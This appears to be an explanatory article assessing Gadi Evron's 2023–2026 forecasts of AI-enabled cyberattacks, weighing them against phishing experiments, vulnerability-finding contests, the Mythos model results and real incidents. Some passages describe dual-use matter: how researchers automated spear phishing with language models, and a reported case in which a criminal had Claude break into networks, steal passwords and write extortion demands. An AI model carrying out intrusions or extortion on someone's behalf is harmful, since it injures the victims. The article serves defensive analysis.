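# Gadi Evron's forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks

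## Evron's work and the moderate view of 2023

Gadi Evron is an Israeli security specialist and the founder of Knostic, a company that sells security for AI agents (language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction). Since 2023 he has published forecasts, many of them with co-authors, of how AI will help people who attack computer systems. The forecasts have become much more pessimistic. In April 2023 he co-wrote a guide for companies, which rated attackers' use of AI as a medium risk. By August 2025 he was warning that cyber defence could break within six months, and in 2026 he helped write a briefing for security executives on how to prepare for AI models that find and exploit software flaws.

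Evron's background is in incident response, which means containing attacks while they are under way. According to his 2026 speaker biography for the ISSA LA Security Summit, he founded Israel's computer emergency response team (CERT), which coordinates defence during attacks, and was chief information security officer (CISO) at the Israeli National Digital Authority. An older profile, Dark Reading's *Gadi Evron*, also lists a post as vice president of cybersecurity strategy at Kaspersky Lab and research on cyber warfare at Tel Aviv University.

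In April 2007 Estonia disclosed plans to move a Russian war memorial out of a town square. Riots and a wave of attacks on Estonian government websites followed. Evron helped the defenders and then wrote the post-mortem, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (TechCentral.ie, *Expert disects Estonian cyber-war*, 2008). On CircleID, a site for internet engineers, he gave the credit to the Estonian CERT and to security staff at the country's banks and internet providers. Botnets, networks of hijacked computers, did only part of the damage. Evron (2010), in *A socio-psychological analysis of the first internet war (Estonia)*, also described "live mobs" who sent pings, the small test messages that check whether a computer is online, to Estonian addresses. A single ping is harmless, but the crowd sent enough of them to do real harm. Evron was therefore thinking about simple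 attacks in very large numbers long before language models existed.

He later founded Cymmetria, a start-up in cyber deception, which means planting decoys for intruders to attack. According to a copy of his CV, Stackforce's *Gadi Evron*, he started Knostic in October 2023 and became CISO-in-residence for AI at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, in August 2025. He also chairs [un]prompted, a conference on AI and security. Much of the research on Knostic's blog concerns malicious add-ons for code editors. Evron has a commercial interest in the subject because Knostic's market grows when companies worry about AI. That is a good reason to check his forecasts against evidence from people who do not have such an interest.

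### How an attack runs

A company's website might let customers upload documents without checking the file names, so that a specially made name causes the server to run the uploaded file as a program. This flaw is a vulnerability. To use it, an attacker still has to build an exploit, which is code or a series of steps that turns the flaw into actual access or damage.

Security people call a flaw a zero-day while the software's vendor does not know of it or has not yet fixed it. Once the vendor knows, it writes and publishes a patch (a corrected version of the program), which every customer then has to install. Publication also helps attackers, who can compare the two versions to see what changed. The time to exploit is the time between a vulnerability becoming known and its first use in an attack. Suppose the company needs three weeks to test and install a patch. It is safe if attackers need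 four weeks to build an exploit, but if they need only one, it is exposed for two weeks, during which they can copy the customer files or encrypt them for ransom.

Phishing is another way to do the same damage. The attacker writes to an employee, poses as the IT department and links to a copy of the company's login page. The employee types in a password and the attacker logs in with it. The software has worked as designed, so no patch would have helped. In ordinary phishing, the attacker sends the same message to thousands of people. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one person and writes a message just for them, which works better but, until recently, took a lot of labour. AI can help attackers both with phishing and with exploiting software flaws, but we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

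### The Team8 guide

The 2023 guide came from Team8, a venture group that builds and funds companies in cybersecurity and other fields, where Evron was then CISO-in-residence. ChatGPT was five months old, employees were already pasting company documents into it, and security executives had to decide whether to allow that. Team8's press release, *New Report Supported by Hundreds of Security Leaders Uncovers Enterprise Risks*, names Evron as one of the guide's authors and credits the text to the firm and its "CISO Village", a community of hundreds of security leaders. According to The Edge Singapore, Microsoft vice president Ann Johnson took part in the drafting, and dozens of CISOs at US companies appear as contributors. The ratings were therefore the judgement of a group that included Evron.

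*A CISOs Guide*, the post in which Evron (2023) introduced the document, was calm in tone. It compared generative AI to the internet, the cloud and smartphones when they were new, and reported the conclusion that its risks "can be managed". The group also corrected an exaggerated fear, held by many companies, that a secret typed into ChatGPT might turn up at once in a competitor's answers. South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT usage could open companies to leaks of corporate secrets and lawsuits* quotes the guide's explanation that language models could not update themselves in real time, though later versions might train on what users had typed.

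Lawton, in *Generative AI Has Its Risks, But the Sky Isn't Falling*, a 2023 article for the trade publication Dark Reading, set out the ratings. The high risks included:

- the privacy and confidentiality of company data
- the security of third-party services that connect to an AI model
- attacks that manipulate the model's own behaviour
- legal and regulatory compliance

The group gave a medium risk rating to "threat actor evolution", meaning better phishing, fraud and social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines). It gave the same rating to copyright problems, insecure AI-written code, bias and damage to reputation. According to Gizmochina (2023), the group also predicted that malware would become easier to write and more common.

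ISTARI, a security firm that summarised the guide, gave a short reason for each high rating but left out the medium ones. The medium rating probably reflects the guide's purpose. Its key questions for a CISO were who in the organisation uses the technology, how to protect data when they do, how to manage the security of the technology itself, and how to balance all this against its value. These all concern the company's own use of AI. Evron and David Cross of Oracle Cloud put the same questions in a talk on the SANS training institute's programme. A CISO can forbid staff to paste source code into a chatbot but cannot control which tools a criminal uses, and companies had defences against phishing long before ChatGPT. If this inference from the guide's purpose is right, "medium" partly reflected where a CISO's attention would do most good and was hardly a considered forecast of how far attackers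 would get.

The rating also fitted what investigators were seeing. In August 2023 the Google-owned threat intelligence firm Mandiant found only limited use of AI in intrusions, mostly in social engineering, according to Virtualization Review's *Report on Bad Actor Gen AI* (2023).

### What AI did for phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested this directly at the end of 2024 in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They built a tool that automates every step of spear phishing. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for a named person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. The prompts drew on the persuasion principles of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who had worked with Evron on the psychology of the Estonian attacks. The team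 recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The click rate was 12 per cent for an ordinary scam email, 54 per cent for an email by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated emails, and 56 per cent for automated emails that a person had lightly edited.

The gap between 12 and 54 per cent is large enough to take seriously even in a small experiment. The tie between AI and the experts is weaker evidence. Each group had about 25 members, so the margin of error on a 54 per cent click rate is nearly 20 points either way. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to a research project, while the AI tool wrote a separate email for each person. The tool also had the affiliation and field that participants had given when they signed up. The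 experiment showed that emails tailored to each person by AI did about as well as one good email from experts. That was still an advance on the year before, when several studies had found that AI needed human help to match experts.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with far more people, 7,741 in all, during a university's phishing awareness training. Their simulated attacker started with only email addresses. A program searched the web for each address and kept the first five results, then language models summarised these into a profile and wrote the email. All the models ran on the researchers' own machines. If a criminal did the same, no AI company could refuse the request or close the account.

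Generic emails got 3.9 per cent of recipients to click, and AI-personalised ones got 10.0 per cent. The paper puts the improvement at 2.74 times, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, gives 2.4. The improvement held whether a person or a model had written the generic email, which suggests that it comes mainly from research on the target rather than from fluent prose. AI now does that research for about three cents an email, or roughly 30 cents in AI costs per click at a 10 per cent click rate.

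People were still much better at it, and the spear phishing emails that the researchers wrote by hand got 24.2 per cent. Heiding and colleagues had found a tie, but here the human writers tailored each message to its recipient, and the models were simple ones that ran locally. BIFOLD expects stronger models to do better, and notes that the participants had all had security training and knew that they were in a study. The two experiments agree on the economics of automation, which Heiding and colleagues estimated could raise the profit from large phishing campaigns by up to 50 times, provided the attacker recovers the cost of building the tool. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 per cent of data breaches. Cheap tailoring could greatly increase spear phishing's share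 of phishing emails.

Language models can also help defenders. In the same work by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to tell how often such a filter would block legitimate email. The team's view seems to have softened since 2024, when they wrote that language models raise attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues allowed that defensive systems might keep pace.

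A click in an experiment is also not the same as a breach, and reports on real attackers are more restrained. In April 2025 the Center for Internet Security's *The Evolving Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Cyber Threat Landscape* (2025) described criminal use of AI as growing but not widespread, partly because the old methods still worked. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share data, found that attackers were producing phishing and deepfakes faster but were no "smarter", according to Help Net Security's *Malicious actors' GenAI use has yet to match the hype*. Google's threat analysts saw the underground market for AI tools mature during 2025, with several products that support phishing. In March 2026 Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers who use AI to invent identities and abuse legitimate access on a large scale and at low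 cost. Microsoft's analysts had seen early experiments with AI agents, but no large-scale use.

Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* gives a much larger figure, reporting phishing click rates that are "450% higher" with AI. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the 54 per cent click rate is exactly 4.5 times the 12 per cent rate, which they correctly describe as an increase of 350 per cent. Microsoft's figure may be the same result, so it would be unwise to count it as separate evidence from real attacks.

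The medium rating for phishing was fair for 2023. In an early experiment with 112 people, reviewed by Czybik and colleagues, GPT-4's emails reached click rates of at most 44 per cent, against 79 per cent for the best human ones. The rating remained an accurate description of what criminals were doing into 2025. But it looks too low given how little a tailored attack would soon cost, and a company revising its risk list today would have good grounds to move phishing up.

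Evron's later warnings do not rest on any of this. They are about how fast AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities, and they barely cover phishing. In October 2025, for example, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) discussed whether organisations might start to write their own patches without waiting for the vendor, which would not help an employee who has just typed a password into a false login page. Bruce Schneier, the essay's first author, had also worked on the phishing experiment with Heiding, so the omission can hardly come from ignorance of the results. Evron had therefore shifted to a different threat as well as moving from "medium" to "high". The public record of Evron's views on AI-enabled attacks in 2024 is thin, so it is difficult to date the shift more closely than between the guide of April 2023 and the warning of August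 2025.

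## The 2025 warning that defence could break within six months

Evron published the warning on LinkedIn in late August 2025 with Heather Adkins, a vice president at Google who leads its Office of Cybersecurity Resilience. In *The AI Vulnerability Cataclysm is Coming*, Adkins and Evron (2025) put the cataclysm six months away, "but hopefully longer", and wrote that within that time AI "could make exploitation so fast it breaks cyber defense". Adkins, however, shared the post as thoughts on the next 12 months.

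They gave no probability and did not define a broken defence, so neither a quiet February 2026 nor one bad attack before then would have settled whether they were right. They also conceded that two older methods, fuzzing and static analysis, still did better than many AI agents. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it crash, and static analysis searches code for mistakes without running it. The title included none of these caveats, and the six-month figure caught people's attention.

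### Why defence might break

The argument starts with vulnerabilities becoming easier to find. AI systems had begun to find them in large numbers, and the teams in one government competition had released their tools for anyone, including attackers, to download.

There are also more flaws to find, because programmers with AI assistants such as Cursor and Copilot write more code. Some practise "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI and accepting the result with little checking. Evron and Adkins cited GitHub's finding that Copilot made developers 55.8 per cent more productive, a 2021 study of flaws in Copilot's code, and a breach of the app Tea that exposed over a million messages. Both Copilot studies predate ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence about the code AI was writing in 2025. It is also uncertain whether Tea was vibe-coded. Troy Bettencourt, the head of IBM's X-Force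 security team, said on the company's podcast Security Intelligence that the app had no security at all but was only "supposedly" vibe-coded, according to the transcript in Learning Library's *AI Threats*.

Attacks would also stop resembling each other. Much defensive software works by recognising things defenders have seen before, so one company's infection helps protect others. That protection is lost if a language model rewrites the malicious program for every victim. Evron and Adkins expected attackers to use AI to disguise each installation, hide their communications and deceive the monitoring software on employees' computers. They listed these techniques as coming "next", so this part of their argument was a forecast.

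Finally, patching remains slow. In a 2024 TechnologIST Talks interview, *The Offense-Defense Balance*, Adkins said that companies had struggled to keep up with patches for five to ten years, and that the side that "runs faster at the software vulnerability problem" would win. If attackers build an exploit in a day instead of a week, a company that needs three weeks to install a patch is exposed for 20 days instead of 14, which is worse but not catastrophic. The number of flaws matters more, because if ten times as many need patching, the same staff cannot install the patches in three weeks, or perhaps at all.

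The warning assumes that attackers benefit before defenders do. A software maker can run the same AI on its own code and fix the flaws before release, and Evron and Adkins allowed that defenders might win "if AI defense catches up". They were pessimistic because, they argued, attackers were already in their "AI singularity moment" and defenders had not reached theirs. They used "singularity" to mean the point at which AI-driven attacks outpace people's ability to respond, not superintelligence. The only attacker they named as evidence was APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

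Their advice was mostly conventional. They told companies to retire old systems, remove unused code, demand products that can be patched while running, and look for flaws in their own systems before attackers do. They also recommended deception, the business of Evron's earlier company Cymmetria, because a decoy can work regardless of which tool the attacker uses. This advice would have helped a company even if the six months passed without incident.

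### The essay with Bruce Schneier

In October Evron and Adkins returned to the subject with Schneier in the magazine CSO. They were now more cautious about the singularity, calling it something "we're potentially looking at". They also explained that imperfect agents could still do great damage because an agent only has to excel at one of four things to be useful to an attacker: speed, scale (how many targets it attacks), scope (how many kinds of task it handles) or sophistication (how difficult its attacks are). The crowd that attacked Estonia in 2007, for example, had scale but almost no sophistication.

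The three wrote that AI agents "rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers" and, a few paragraphs later, that the most skilled people would probably keep an edge for now. Both claims can be true if agents are better at some tasks and worse at others. But none of the evidence in the essay compares an agent with elite hackers on a hard attack. Bettencourt's team at IBM, which attacks systems for a living, had tested several commercial AI tools for possible use in its own work. It found them good at scanning for flaws and choosing which to exploit, but not close to chaining several exploits together, as real intruders do. The claim that the most skilled people keep an edge for now is therefore better supported than the claim that agents rival them. The essay's main argument doesn't depend on agents matching elite hackers, because speed or scale would be enough.

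The authors then sketched how defence might develop, in four overlapping phases:

- **The vulnerability researcher changes.** AI takes over laborious work and lets many more people do it, much as the program IDA Pro did for reverse engineering (working out how software functions without its source code).
- **VulnOps emerges.** The name follows DevOps, the practice of running software development and operations as one continuous process. Companies would make the search for vulnerabilities a repeatable part of their operations, with AI tools that they buy or build.
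- **Software production changes.** AI looks for flaws at every stage of development and repairs them before customers receive the program.
- **Networks heal themselves.** Organisations find and patch flaws in the software they already run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor.

The last phase would remove the delay that the whole warning depends on. It would also raise hard questions about who is liable when a home-made patch breaks something and whether the vendor would still support the product. The essay gives no dates for the phases, but in the 2024 interview Adkins had expected "relatively self healing" systems by 2050. She thought engineers would build the technology sooner, but businesses, auditors and regulators would take longer to accept it. If she is right, the remedy could arrive decades after the danger. The three authors called their scenarios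 "speculations" and acknowledged that AI-enabled attacks might not develop as they feared.

### The evidence for AI's ability to find flaws

Companies use the platform HackerOne to invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, often for a reward. In June 2025 XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's systems), took first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. Schneier, Adkins and Evron credited XBOW with finding over 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months.

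XBOW's own account, *The Road to Top 1*, supports a smaller number. Of the nearly 1,060 reports XBOW submitted, companies had fixed the flaws described in 130 and accepted another 303, together about 41 per cent. A further 158 were new or awaiting review. Of the rest, 208 were duplicates, 209 were "informative", meaning they needed no immediate fix, and 36 did not apply.

People also did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. XBOW's staff built the system that picked promising targets. They worked through some companies' rules by hand and reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. Conventional programs checked many of the findings, for example by opening the target page in a browser to see whether the injected code ran. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt warned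 against trusting a language model's report of a vulnerability.

XBOW did show that AI could find real flaws in live systems without seeing their source code. One was a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product for remote access, which affected over 2,000 machines. But a high volume of reports probably explains much of XBOW's ranking, which doesn't show that it could beat the best hackers at their hardest work. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, announced that the company would stop pursuing a high leaderboard rank and described its product as an aid to human testers. About 45 per cent of XBOW's findings were still unfixed, which supports the point about slow patching better than anything in the August post.

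The claim about DARPA, the US military's research agency, needs more correction. Evron and Adkins wrote that teams in its AI Cyber Challenge had found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours, and the October essay called these "new vulnerabilities in a target system". According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers had planted 63 synthetic flaws in real open-source programs, and the seven finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43. The systems also found 18 real flaws.

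Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the final lasted about 143 hours. The essay gives the figure as four hours "of compute", which hardly fits a contest in which each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing. The cost is more striking than the speed. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney put total spending at $359,000, or about $152 per successful task.

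Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of this required AI. They ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs for up to six hours at a time, and it could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competitors' systems found 22 that the fuzzer could not, mostly thanks to language models. For instance, random changes to a file rarely produce a valid PDF form, but a model can read the code, work out the format and write a file that reaches the flaw. In 15 of the 22 cases, the task had already narrowed the search to a recent change in the code. The comparison supports the August post's concession about fuzzing, but it also shows that AI could already do much more than fuzzing. The researchers' final count of real, unplanted flaws was 25.

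The challenge tested defence, however. Teams proved a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it, usually by crashing the program. An attacker would still have to turn that crash into access. Patches scored more than discoveries, but they were unreliable. Around 84 per cent of the winning team's patches were correct, against 23 per cent for another finalist. Few companies would let a self-healing network apply patches unsupervised at such error rates.

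Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in software. Evron and his co-authors wrote that it had found "dozens", but Çelebi (2025) reports in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* that Adkins herself had announced the "first 20" on 4 August 2025. In a TechCrunch excerpt on Slashdot, a Google spokesperson said that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help and that an expert had checked the reports before they went out. Google withheld the severity of the flaws until the software's maintainers could fix them.

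A separate case, in which AI helped defenders catch up with attackers who had a head start, is more useful for judging the race between the two. Google's *A summer of security* describes a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Using a lead from Google's threat analysts, Big Sleep found the flaw while it was at risk of being exploited.

### The evidence from real attacks

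Ukraine's computer emergency response team discovered the malware LAMEHUG in July 2025 and linked it to APT28. LAMEHUG used a language model to write its instructions during the attack, whereas most malware carries its instructions with it. The instructions were first to survey the victim's computer and then to collect data. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's researchers, who call the program PromptSteal, described it as the first known use of AI-powered malware in a real attack.

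This was an early form of the attack that Evron and Adkins feared, in which the commands differ from one victim to the next. But the model did not find a vulnerability or build an exploit. A competent programmer could have written such commands in advance, so the attackers' gain depends on whether varying the commands defeats detection. The discovery of LAMEHUG did not settle that.

The extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025 covered much more of an attack. Schneier, Adkins and Evron wrote that a criminal used Anthropic's model Claude to survey networks, break into them and steal passwords. Claude then chose which data to take, worked out how much money to demand and wrote the extortion emails. Evron and Adkins had not cited the case in their August post. It is the strongest evidence in the October essay because the victims were real and one person had delegated work that would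 normally need several skills. The essay's summary leaves out how often the criminal had to step in and how Claude got into the networks. Claude might have used a new flaw, an old one that the victims had not patched, or stolen passwords, and only a new flaw would support the fear of faster vulnerability discovery. Anthropic was able to disrupt the operation only because the criminal was using its model.

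XBOW, the DARPA teams and Google found new flaws with permission and, in the last two cases, with access to the source code. The Russian group and the extortionist attacked real victims, but neither is known to have used a flaw that AI had discovered. The forecast required attackers to use AI-discovered flaws against real victims, at a speed that none of these cases measured. The closest example in the essay was a research team that used public information to reproduce hundreds of known vulnerabilities quickly in September 2025. An attacker has to do much the same work after a flaw becomes public, so this example bears directly on the time to exploit.

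### The charge of hype

On the IBM podcast, Bettencourt said he saw "some FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) in the forecast, a common charge against people who sell security. He called six months "wildly unreasonable" but thought Evron might be right in a couple of years. His colleague Cris Thomas objected that people who imagine attackers improving with AI forget that defenders will improve too.

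Evron and Adkins had tried to head off the charge of alarmism in the post itself by writing that they had avoided it throughout their careers. Evron later discussed the "AI Cataclysm" on the Down the Security Rabbithole Podcast. The summary of the episode, *Weaponized AI is Real Now What Pt 1*, explains the term partly as a change in the effort, expertise and time that an attack takes. It is much easier to argue for such a change than for a collapse of cyber defence within six months.

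In The Prodcast's *The One With Heather Adkins*, recorded on 11 November 2025, the hosts asked Adkins whether AI hackers were real. She replied that they were real and coming, but that "we shouldn't be scared". She said attackers were then using language models much as ordinary businesses did, to save labour. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly reported productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in the last quarter of 2025. Adkins also expected AI attackers to waste a lot of time on things that do not work, which makes each extra layer of defence worth having.

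In December the hosts of Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025) asked her how much of the "AI Hacking Singularity" was "hyperbole to shock the complacent". ThreatCluster's *AI-powered cyberattack kits are 'just a matter of time,' warns Google exec* reported that her greatest fear was that a criminal could tell a model to hack any company and have full control of its systems a week later. She thought a complete toolkit of this kind was probably still a few years away. If it came, she expected a "slow ramp" over six to 18 months, and she thought it might not feel so shocking because defenders were adopting the same tools.

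This did not strictly retract the August post, which was about the speed of exploitation. AI could speed that up a great deal before anyone built a tool that runs a whole attack. But the post would have read very differently if it had said "a few years" and "slow ramp", and that timeline is close to Bettencourt's estimate of a couple of years.

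## The 2026 briefing for CISOs and its predictions

### RAPTOR and the months before Mythos

In the autumn of 2025, Evron, Cuthbert, the reverse engineer Thomas Dullien and two others built RAPTOR, a free, open-source program for finding software flaws. It is the kind of tool Evron had been warning about, and it runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

RAPTOR first runs conventional static analysis and fuzzing. These methods raise many false alarms, so the model reads the code around each finding to assess whether an attacker could exploit it. The model can then write a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is exploitable, and draft a patch. RAPTOR ranks a finding higher if an attack would be easy and very damaging, and lower if the flaw takes long to detect.

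Evron and colleagues created RAPTOR's code repository on 17 October 2025. SourcePulse's April 2026 catalogue entry, *raptor*, gives the project's age as five months, so the public release probably came in November. The developers called it an early release, held together by "vibe coding and duct tape". They seem to have wanted to show that a few people could automate much of a vulnerability researcher's routine with a model that anyone can rent. RAPTOR makes that plausible, but it is poor evidence of what a novice could do, because the team includes Dullien.

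Evron made the claim about novices himself in an interview with the software security specialist Gary McGraw, released on 2 March as *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 154* (McGraw, 2026), five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. Evron said that attackers had reached a "micro-singularity". He said the ability to find and exploit flaws was passing from researchers to engineers, then to analysts, and finally to "your family at home". Companies therefore no longer had time, he argued, to put off patching until it suited their staff.

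He also seemed to have changed his mind about alarmism, which he and Adkins had disowned in August 2025. He told McGraw that the industry was slow to see how fast it had to move "because we don't use enough FUD". McGraw saw a lot of truth in this and recalled that researchers once had to frighten Netscape and Microsoft into paying attention. The remark is still a reason to read Evron's later statements with care, because someone who thinks the audience is not frightened enough may choose more frightening wording.

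McGraw worried that models trained on AI-generated text would gradually lose the unusual material that makes them robust. Evron expected money and competition to solve the problem. McGraw hoped he was right but doubted that the industry would get past it so easily. Evron also argued that even if the next three years' models were useless, people had barely begun to use what the current ones could do. This argument matters more for his forecasts, since it means that attacks could get worse even if AI progress stopped.

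### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In October 2026 it widened access to its most capable models for security professionals who pass its checks.

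Anthropic's researchers reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because over 99 per cent of the flaws still had no patch. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them, so the count of "thousands" is partly extrapolated from that sample.

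The figures that Evron's briefing took from Anthropic come from a test on Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the browser, which Mozilla then fixed. Anthropic gave each model the version from before the fixes and 50 groups of crashes, and asked it to turn one into an exploit that runs the attacker's code. Mythos succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice. The briefing also cites a 72 per cent success rate for Mythos, which comes from the same experiment. Anthropic's system card, the technical report on the model, lists 250 attempts, and 181 out of 250 is 72.4 per cent.

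Almost all of Mythos's 181 successful attempts to break into Firefox used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, the success rate fell to 4.4 per cent, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card. Anthropic also ran the test without the sandbox, which in a real browser keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer.

The result was still a large advance over Opus 4.6. Mythos reliably picked out the most promising flaws and could exploit four different ones, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. In a separate case, Mythos combined four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that did escape the sandbox. In outside tests, Mythos completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the simulation had no active defenders. It failed on a simulated industrial system.

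### The briefing and its forecasts

Evron's group responded with *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a 29-page briefing on building a "Mythos-ready" security programme. It is dated 12 April, five days after the announcement. Evron was the lead author, with Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute. Adkins and Schneier contributed, as did Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. SANS Institute (2026) counted more than 60 named contributors and over 250 CISO reviewers. Evron said the group produced the briefing in three days because CISOs "needed it now, not when it was perfect".

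The haste shows in some of the evidence. The briefing repeats the mistaken four-hour figure for DARPA's contest and overstates XBOW's result, crediting it with outperforming every human hacker on HackerOne. The forecasts, on the other hand, are more specific than those of August 2025:

- More waves of AI-discovered vulnerabilities will follow the one from Project Glasswing.
- Other leading companies' models will have similar offensive abilities within months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, will have them within six months to a year, or between October 2026 and April 2027.
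- Vendors will disclose flaws and publish patches faster than security teams can cope with at their present size.
- Plans will go out of date so quickly that even long-term goals should be at most a quarter away.

Of the four forecasts, only the one about open-weight models has a clear deadline, and whether it comes true depends heavily on what "similar" means. A model might match Mythos at finding flaws but fall far short at exploiting them, as Opus 4.6 did. This forecast is also the most important, because Project Glasswing protects people only while Anthropic controls who can use a model like Mythos. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot cut off their access the way Anthropic can close a customer's account.

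### Why patching favours attackers

Evron, who summarised the briefing on Knostic's blog, accepted that AI also helps developers write patches faster and reduces defects in new software. He argued that attackers still gain more, because a patch protects only the customers who have installed it, and publishing it shows everyone else where the flaw was.

Mythos made that second problem much worse. Carlini and colleagues gave it the public identifier of a known flaw and the code change that fixed it, and it wrote a working exploit with no human help. One such exploit, which combined several flaws to take full control of a Linux machine, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported a further test in June, in which Mythos took hours to exploit flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system), work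 that used to take weeks. The flaws had become public after the models' training data ended, so Mythos could not have remembered a published exploit.

Companies cannot speed up installation as much, because they have to check that a patch breaks nothing and find a time to restart the system. The number of patches then becomes a problem in itself. If a team can install 50 patches a week and vendors start to publish 60, the backlog grows by ten a week. After 12 weeks the team is 120 patches behind, which is more than two weeks' work.

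This argument applies to a transition period. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more from AI in the long run, as they eventually did from fuzzing, because developers will be able to fix flaws before releasing software.

To show how little time remains, the briefing uses the Zero Day Clock by Sergej Epp, CISO of the security company Sysdig. Epp matched 3,533 vulnerabilities with exploits for them, using two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used and a database of exploit code. The clock's average time to exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 4.9 months in 2023, 23 days in 2025 and nine hours in 2026.

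The average had therefore fallen by more than 80 per cent by 2023, when models could do little to help with exploits, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. The method probably exaggerates the recent fall as well. If the clock assigns each flaw to the year it became public, then when Epp published the figures in March, a flaw from 2018 had had about eight years to attract a late exploit, while one from 2026 had had three months at most. The average could not yet include slow cases from 2026. It also leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited, so nine hours is not how long a company has to fix a typical flaw. The clock is better evidence that the fastest attacks have become very fast.

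### The actions and their deadlines

The briefing lists 13 risks and rates five as critical, including faster exploitation. Three years earlier, the Team8 guide had rated attackers' use of AI as medium. The briefing also proposes 11 actions, each with a start date and a time horizon.

The first action is to have AI agents search the company's own code for vulnerabilities this week. Carlini and colleagues thought that models already on sale could find many hundreds of vulnerabilities for companies that had never tried this, so companies did not need Mythos. The urgency makes sense because attackers cannot use flaws that the company has already fixed. But the action deliberately skips the usual governance, so a company could give an agent access to its source code before deciding what the agent may do there. The briefing lists unmanaged AI agents among the critical risks.

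The briefing advises companies to patch faster, but also to let some updates "cool down" before installing them. The delay protects against supply-chain attacks, in which a criminal takes over a widely used software component and publishes a malicious update. A company that waits may find out that the update is malicious before installing it. But if the update fixes a vulnerability, waiting leaves the company exposed.

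The briefing acknowledged the conflict and called for policies that allow for it. As a partial solution, Carlini and colleagues suggested treating updates that fix publicly listed vulnerabilities as urgent and letting other updates wait. But a criminal who controls a component could present a malicious update as a security fix, so somebody still has to check where an urgent update came from and what it changes.

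The last action is to set up VulnOps, the idea from the October essay, within 12 months. The briefing calls for a permanent team that covers all the software a company uses, including other firms' products. It recommends designing the team around triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, because a search is of little use if it produces more reports than anyone can read. A year is a reasonable time to hire and train such a team, but this deadline is hard to reconcile with the advice to set no goal more than a quarter away.

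The tools the briefing recommends include RAPTOR and OpenAnt, an open-source tool from Evron's company, Knostic. Both are free, so the direct conflict of interest is modest. The advice to introduce AI agents throughout the security team raises a more serious conflict, because Knostic sells protection for agents, and Evron's summary of the briefing ends by promoting it. Knostic's chief technology officer, Sounil Yu, was also a contributing author. The advice may well be right, and the many contributors from elsewhere make it less likely that one company's interests shaped it. The briefing's more traditional recommendations, such as dividing networks into segments and requiring a second login step that resists phishing, don't particularly benefit Knostic.

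### The authors' reservations

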